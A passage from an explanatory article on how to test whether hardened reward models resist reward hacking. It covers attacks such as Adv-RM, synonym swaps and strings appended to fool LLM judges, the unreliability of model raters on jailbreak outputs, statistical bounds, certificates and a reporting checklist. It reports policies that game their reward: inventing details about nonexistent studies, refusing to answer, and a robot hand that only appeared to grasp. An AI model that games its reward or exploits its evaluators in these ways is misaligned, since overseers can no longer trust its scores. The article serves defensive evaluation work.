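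A policy can be seriously damaged while its gold curve stays flat. Wang and colleagues also asked the trained policies factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained on a Qwen-based reward model invented details about the nonexistent items in 97% to 100% of cases. Llama policies trained on a Llama-based reward model stopped answering, and their share of correct answers to plain factual questions fell from 35% to 2%. The gold models penalised false answers, scoring responses that adopted a suggested wrong answer well below those that didn't. But the ordinary evaluation prompts rarely included such questions, so the average barely reflected the damage. A gold measure therefore needs prompts that can reveal this kind of damage, as well as an accurate rater.

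### Curves before and after hardening

In a re-attack by policy training, the tester trains one new policy against the original reward model and another against the hardened one, using the same optimiser, starting point and budget. The tester then compares how the two policies' gold scores change during training. If hardening has worked, the gold score of the policy trained against the hardened model should peak later, peak higher or fall less.

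Bukharin and colleagues write that, before their own attack, the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness was to measure the time until reward hacking occurs. In their synthetic test, policies trained on the conventional reward model performed best after 50 steps, and hardening mainly prevented the later decline.

Suppose hardening leaves $\alpha$ at 0.6 and lowers $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15. The formula then moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to about 403, the divergence at which the policy trained on the original model had lost its entire gain. The shift is this large because $\beta$ enters through an exponential. For the same reason, underestimating $\beta$ by 5% would put the original peak's divergence 37% too high. A tester should therefore keep training until the gold score falls, rather than rely on a fitted curve to predict the peak.

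The choice of horizontal axis also affects whether a hardening appears to work. If a "hardening" only halved every score, then with a fixed drift penalty it would have the same effect as doubling the penalty. The policy would stay closer to its starting point, and its gold score might never fall. Plotted against training steps, the change would look like a success, although every exploit would remain. Plotting the gold score against KL divergence would show that the policy had only stopped at a lower divergence. That comparison works only for a single optimiser, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same amount of optimisation.

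### One attack, three raters

Reward models in use have no simulated gold model to check against, so a rater has to judge the attack, and the choice of rater can change the result completely. Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM to attack three leading reward models and had people, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B judge the results. An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored one response higher but the rater preferred the other.

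| Target | Attack | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Synonyms | 19.61% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83.01% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Synonyms | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 78.85% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B | Synonyms | 17.86% | 38% | 2% |

A developer who used only Llama 405B would have concluded that the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B mostly failed, while the human raters found that it mostly succeeded. This gap of 59 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The 12-point gap between the human raters and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, since four people rated only 50 samples per method.

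The disagreement may come partly from how successes were counted. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times, so inconsistent preferences lowered the success rate. The human raters could call two responses equally good. That may explain why they counted fewer successes than DeepSeek-R1 for the synonym attack, which changes little in a response.

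Llama 405B disagreed sharply about only one target, which counting rules can't explain. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool models used as raters. The exploit here was nonsense in the middle of a long text, which the target rewarded and Llama 405B may have overlooked. The target and Llama 405B also share a base family, so they may have learned some of the same errors. A general preference for Llama's writing is a less likely cause, because a Llama model wrote the attacks on all three targets.

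Llama-Nemotron 70B was also the gold model in the synthetic test of Adv-RM, so the gold model itself had exploits. This probably did little harm to the test, because the policies were optimising against other reward models and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

The risk is greater when the optimiser has access to the rater. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score for 2% of training responses, and heavily penalised those that the proxy had overrated. The share of the proxy's gain that the gold model did not confirm fell from 41% to 20%. But independent judges preferred the resulting policy to its starting point in 67.2% of comparisons, hardly more than the 66.6% without the checks. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used the independent judges as their main measure, because a gold model used in training is no longer neutral.

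### Judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests model raters on the outputs of attacks, where a robustness evaluation needs them most. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five jailbreak methods on four open language models. A first judge picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 were harmful by the human labels, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by mistake.)

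The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Adjusting the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much, because the judges' scores hardly separated the two groups.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem either. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. In the study by Wang and colleagues, judges agreed with the gold measure on about 86% of ordinary pairs, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason not to assume the same accuracy on an optimiser's responses.

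The near-chance result applies to a difficult selection of cases. People labelled only the responses that the first judge had flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The selection also excluded harmful responses that the first judge had missed, so the study can't show how often judges underestimate an attack's success. These judges looked for harm, whereas a test of a reward model needs a judge of response quality, so the exact accuracies don't carry over.

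### How rater errors change a success rate

Let $t$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the rater recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is

$$a = t s + (1-t) f.$$

False positives inflate an attack's measured success rate, especially when the attack makes many attempts and counts the best. If a rater wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that gets only harmless responses in 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful.

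False negatives lower the reported success rate and can make hardening look more effective than it was. Suppose the true success rate falls from 90% to 60%, and $f$ is 5% throughout. The rater detects 90% of the original exploits but only 20% of the new ones, because it shares the errors that remain in the hardened reward model. The reported rate then falls from 81.5% to 14%. Adv-RM's own decline over successive rounds could be overstated for the same reason, since DeepSeek-R1 was the judge.

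A correction measured on one target may be wrong for another. If the human verdicts are right, Llama 405B detected at most 29% of the successes against Llama-Nemotron 70B, but against Nemotron 340B it counted slightly more successes than people did.

A tester can estimate both kinds of error by having people check random samples of the reported successes and the reported failures, separately for each attack and each target. Suppose a model rater reports 240 successes in 1,000 attempts. People confirm 95% of the sampled successes but find that 78% of the sampled failures were really successes. The corrected rate is

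$$0.24 \times 0.95 + 0.76 \times 0.78 \approx 82\%.$$

Checking only the reported successes would have given 23%.

Human labels have limits too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball instead of actually grasping it. People can easily spot missing punctuation or a paragraph of nonsense, but they may not notice that a study with a plausible title is invented unless they look it up.

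## What each kind of result supports

Once raters have separated real exploits from deserved scores, a test of a hardened reward model has four possible outcomes, depending on whether a fixed attack still works and whether a fresh attack works. A fresh attack can refute a claim of robustness by succeeding once, but it can't prove the claim however many times it fails.

### When an attack works

A fixed attack that still works is the easiest conclusive result to obtain. It shows that the hardened model still rewards exploits its developers already knew about, which is enough to reject the model without running a new optimiser against it.

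Old attacks sometimes succeed where a purpose-built one has failed. One of the nine methods that Athalye and colleagues examined detects adversarial images by measuring how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its developers' own adaptive attack had failed, so they argued that the method was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence adversarial images made for the original classifier, without using knowledge of the detector.

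How much a successful fresh attack refutes depends on the wording of the claim. One success on 128 prompts refutes the claim that no exploits exist in the search space, but it would take about 12 to refute the claim that at most 5% of prompts have one, since fewer could easily be chance. Even when an attack succeeds, the hardening may still have made exploits rarer or harder to find. To measure that, the tester has to run an equally strong attack on the original model.

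A tester should also check that the attack caused the success. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports two baselines for its test of strings added to wrong solutions. Without an added string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong solutions, so the strings caused nearly all of the 58.1% success rate against Omni-Judge. The judges also approved at least 96.3% of the reference answers. This matters because a judge that rejected everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

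If the defence uses randomness, a single high score may be luck. For two randomised image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues also reported results under a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

A policy in training sees only scores, so an attack that succeeds by reading the weights shows that an exploit exists, but not that a policy would find it. Developers may object for this reason that white-box access is unrealistic, but attacks that use only scores can be just as strong, as Tamber and colleagues showed with masked-model swaps. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some details secret, but think a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. White-box access also makes a failed attack more informative, because the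 tester had more help than a policy would get.

Many attacks produce strange text, and a policy kept near its starting model by an ordinary drift penalty would probably never write gibberish like TOMPA's. But a policy can do damage without writing gibberish. In one summarisation experiment by Ono and colleagues, ordinary training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ raised the gold reward up to a KL divergence of about 100 and lowered it afterwards. The fresh attack is therefore still worth running, under the developers' own penalty. Developers who later lower the penalty, or use the reward model to score text from other sources, need a new test.

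### When a fixed attack fails

A failed replay shows that the hardening worked on the known exploits and suggests that it also worked on close variants. Zhao and colleagues call their hardened judges "consistently immune to all attacks", which is close to accurate for the ten strings on their list but not for attacks in general, as the longer list in *AdvJudge-Zero* showed.

A failed replay of the original attack shows little more than that this attack no longer works, because a replay would usually fail whether the hardening was broad or narrow. Suppose a tester thinks the two are equally likely, and expects a replay to fail 99% of the time after a broad fix and 95% after a narrow one. A failed replay should then raise the tester's confidence in a broad fix only from 50% to 51%. If a fresh attack would fail 90% of the time after a broad fix but only 10% after a narrow one, its failure should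 raise that confidence from 50% to 90%.

Fixed attacks are still the right tool for several jobs, most obviously regression testing. Retraining a reward model can make old exploits work again, so it makes sense to keep every confirmed exploit and replay them all on each new version. The collection should grow with every successful fresh attack.

Replays are also useful for screening because they take little compute. Scoring both responses in all 1,203 pairs of RewardHackBench takes 2,406 evaluations, while the beam search of Tamber and colleagues could use about 131,000 on a single response. Developers with twenty candidate models can replay known exploits on all of them, discard the models that fail, and run the search only on the rest.

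A fixed set can also show which of several models handles a known fault best, provided that none of them was used to select the examples. A model used for selection would look worse than the others for that reason alone.

Finally, a fixed test is appropriate when nobody can adapt to the reward model. Suppose developers use one to filter a collection of web pages written before the model existed. The pages can't change in response to the scores, so a random sample from the same collection is a fair test, as long as the tester filters it in the same way and checks the pages that pass. If the developers then publish the filter and people start writing pages to pass it, the test no longer applies.

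Adaptive testing can make defences harder to compare. If every defence faces a different attack, a lower success rate may only mean that its attacker was less skilled. Testers can reduce this problem by holding everything except the attack constant, including the prompts, the search space, the budget and the criterion for success. Tamber and colleagues did this for their seven reward models, and ran the same search algorithms afresh on each.

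Comparisons between models still have limits. Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt on which any of the models they evaluated already preferred a rejected response, so adding a weak model could change the prompts for all the others. A uniform search may also work better against one defence than another. A tester can therefore report both a common attack, to compare models, and the strongest attack on each model, to estimate how vulnerable it is.

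### When a fresh attack fails

A failed fresh attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack is stronger, has a larger budget and covers more of the search space. Statistical methods can quantify part of this relationship.

Suppose the attack fails on all of $n$ prompts. If it would succeed on a share $p$ of all prompts from the same source, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

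$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 128 prompts, the bound is 2.3%. It applies only to new prompts from the same source, under the same attack with the same budget. If the tester removed difficult prompts beforehand, as in the comparison above, the new prompts must also pass the same filter.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Tamber and colleagues attacked three rejected responses for each of 100 prompts. If all 300 attempts had failed, the bound would have been 1.0% counting attempts and 3.0% counting prompts. The higher figure is safer, because attempts on the same prompt have to beat the same preferred response and may tend to succeed or fail together.

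$p_{\max}$ is an upper bound on this attack's success rate, which may be much lower than the share of prompts with an exploit. If one run has probability $q$ of finding an exploit on a prompt that has one, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable prompts is $p_{\max}/q$. With $q = 0.2$, no successes on 128 prompts would still be compatible with as many as 11.6% of prompts having an exploit.

Repeating the attack on each prompt helps if the runs are independent. Five runs would find an exploit with probability

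$$1 - (1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67,$$

which lowers the bound to 3.4%. Fourteen runs would be needed to reach a probability of 95%. But if the attack always finds exploits on a fifth of the vulnerable prompts and never on the others, one run also succeeds with an average probability of 0.2, and further runs add nothing. New random seeds can correct bad luck, but they can't correct a blind spot. A different optimiser might, and planted weaknesses can help to estimate $q$.

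When some attacks succeed, the tester should report an interval instead of a one-sided bound. *AdvJudge-Zero* gives a 95% interval of 55.3% to 60.8% for the attack success rate on Omni-Judge, based on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. This interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so a longer list of attack strings could easily push the success rate above it.

Researchers disagree about how to treat an attacker's computing budget. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificial limits on it, such as allowing fewer than several thousand steps. In their view, a defence is not more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Tamber and colleagues treat a slower attack as a sign of greater robustness.

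For reward models, it is reasonable to measure how long a defence delays an exploit, because developers decide how long to train the policy. A defence that quadruples the effort needed to find an exploit may protect a training run of known length. To test this, the attack has to apply more optimisation than the run could, and the result doesn't extend to longer runs.

The most practical objection to fresh attacks is the compute they need. Tamber and colleagues needed about 9 hours on four H100 chips to train a 3-billion-parameter reward model with combined hardening. Their most demanding attack took about 24 hours on one H100 for each model, or about five minutes per response, which is two thirds of the chip time used for training. Anyone who can train the model can therefore run this attack, although an attack that trains a policy can take much more compute, as it did in Adv-RM.

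Testers can also work in stages, starting with a replay and a small search and stopping as soon as either refutes the claim. Only a model that passes every earlier stage needs the full search. Developers who can't run the full search can still use the model, but they should make a weaker claim about its robustness.

### Counting the worst case for each prompt

A tester who has run several attacks should count the best one for each prompt, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ prompts

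$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s_a(x)\ \ge\ \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of the best single attack. If three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 prompts, that rate is 30%, but the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeds could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

The left-hand side is the better estimate because a policy can learn one trick for coding questions and another for medical ones. Averaging over attacks would be even worse, because developers could improve their result by adding a useless attack.

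Taking the worst case lets the rater's false positives accumulate across attacks, just as they do across repeated attempts by one attack. This makes it even more important for humans to check the reported successes.

### Guarantees that need no attacker

A certificate is a proof that a model's verdict on a given input stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it. It covers all attacks within that distance, including ones nobody has thought of, so it can provide positive evidence of robustness, which a failed attack can't.

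To compute interval bounds, the tester starts with the range of values each input number may take and works out the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could have. The tester then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and continues until the score has a range. If the highest possible score for a bad response is below the reference's score, no input in the starting range is an exploit.

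This method never misses an exploit, but it often fails to rule out exploits that don't exist. Suppose $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, one unit computes $x$, and another computes $-x$. Their sum is always 0, but the method treats the two units separately and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The excess tends to grow with every layer, which is a serious problem for most reward models because they are so deep. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) cites work by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues that applied interval bounds to symbol substitutions.

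Randomised smoothing replaces the model's verdict with a vote. The tester adds random noise to the input many times, records the model's verdict each time, and takes the most common one. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so it can't swing the vote very far. As Ono and colleagues explain, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that a sufficiently clear majority can't change within a certain distance of the original input. For two possible verdicts and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, that distance is

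$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is the majority's share of the vote and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 99% majority, $R$ is about 1.16. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same idea to bound the total reward that an agent earns under an attack of limited size. That certificate covers the agent's behaviour and not the correctness of the reward.

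Certificates for text classifiers count edits because distances between vectors mean little for text. *CERT-ED* (2024) runs the model on many copies of each text, with tokens deleted at random from each copy, and takes a vote. Its guarantee covers changes up to a given edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. The method estimates vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model.

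*CluCERT* (2025) covers word substitutions, and the basic step of its proof shows how small such guarantees can be. Suppose an attacker changes $d$ words in a text of $n$ words, and each vote uses only $s$ words chosen at random. The chance that none of the changed words is among them is at least

$$\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

When none of the changed words are among those kept, the model sees the same input as before. The vote can therefore shift by at most one minus the probability of this happening. For a 200-word response with 20 words kept, that probability is 59% when the attacker changes five words. A 95% majority could then fall no lower than 54%, so the verdict would stay the same. With six changed words, the majority could fall below half, so the verdict is no longer guaranteed. *CluCERT* refines this bound by accounting for how stable the verdict is when the meaning stays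 the same.

An allowance of five words is small, because the masked-model attack on the reward model with combined hardening took about 83 steps on average, and a policy can write an entirely new response. In the example, the reward model would also have to judge each response from a tenth of its words, which would make it much less accurate.

No published certificate seems to limit how much a reward model's score can rise when the text of a response changes. The closest is Ono and colleagues' radius $\Delta_j$, which covers changes to the scoring layer's weights with the response held fixed.

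The perturbation size that matters in this method, $\epsilon$, varies from batch to batch. In one set of experiments, Ono and colleagues set it so that 40% of responses had a radius smaller than $\epsilon$ and so had no guarantee at that size, however good the reward model was.

For other kinds of change, the radius is only a statistical guide. When Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, a response's radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often its advantage kept its sign. The correlation was 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings. Responses with larger radii also agreed more often with the gold model. But a certificate guarantees only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. An exploit with a very large lead in score may have a large radius even though the reward model is wrong to prefer it.

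Certificates for text would complement attacks if they became practical. Suppose a certificate rules out exploits on 40% of prompts, and an attack over the same search space succeeds on 35%. The share of vulnerable prompts must then be between 35% and 60%. The attack alone would give testers only the lower limit.

### What to report

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within a stated limit on alterations against an attacker with full white-box access. A claim about a reward model needs more detail, because the search space and the measure of success vary more from test to test. Tramèr and colleagues also complain that papers usually describe only the attack that finally worked, which leaves readers to guess what else the researchers tried. A robustness report should state:

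- the exact claim, including the search space, the drift penalty and the intended uses of the reward model
- the version of the model and any surrounding defences, with confirmation that the last attack came after the last change
- what the attacker knew and could access, such as the weights, scores, design and training data
- every attack tried, including those that failed, with its objective, starting points, budget and number of runs
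- evidence that each attack works, such as the share of planted weaknesses it found
- the criterion for success, the rater, and the rater's error rates on a sample checked by people
- the number and source of the prompts, any filtering, and a confidence interval
- the success rate of each attack as its budget grows, and the worst case for each prompt across all attacks
- the same results for the original model, along with both models' ordinary accuracy and their error rates without an attack
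- the results of any replayed attacks, listed separately from the fresh ones
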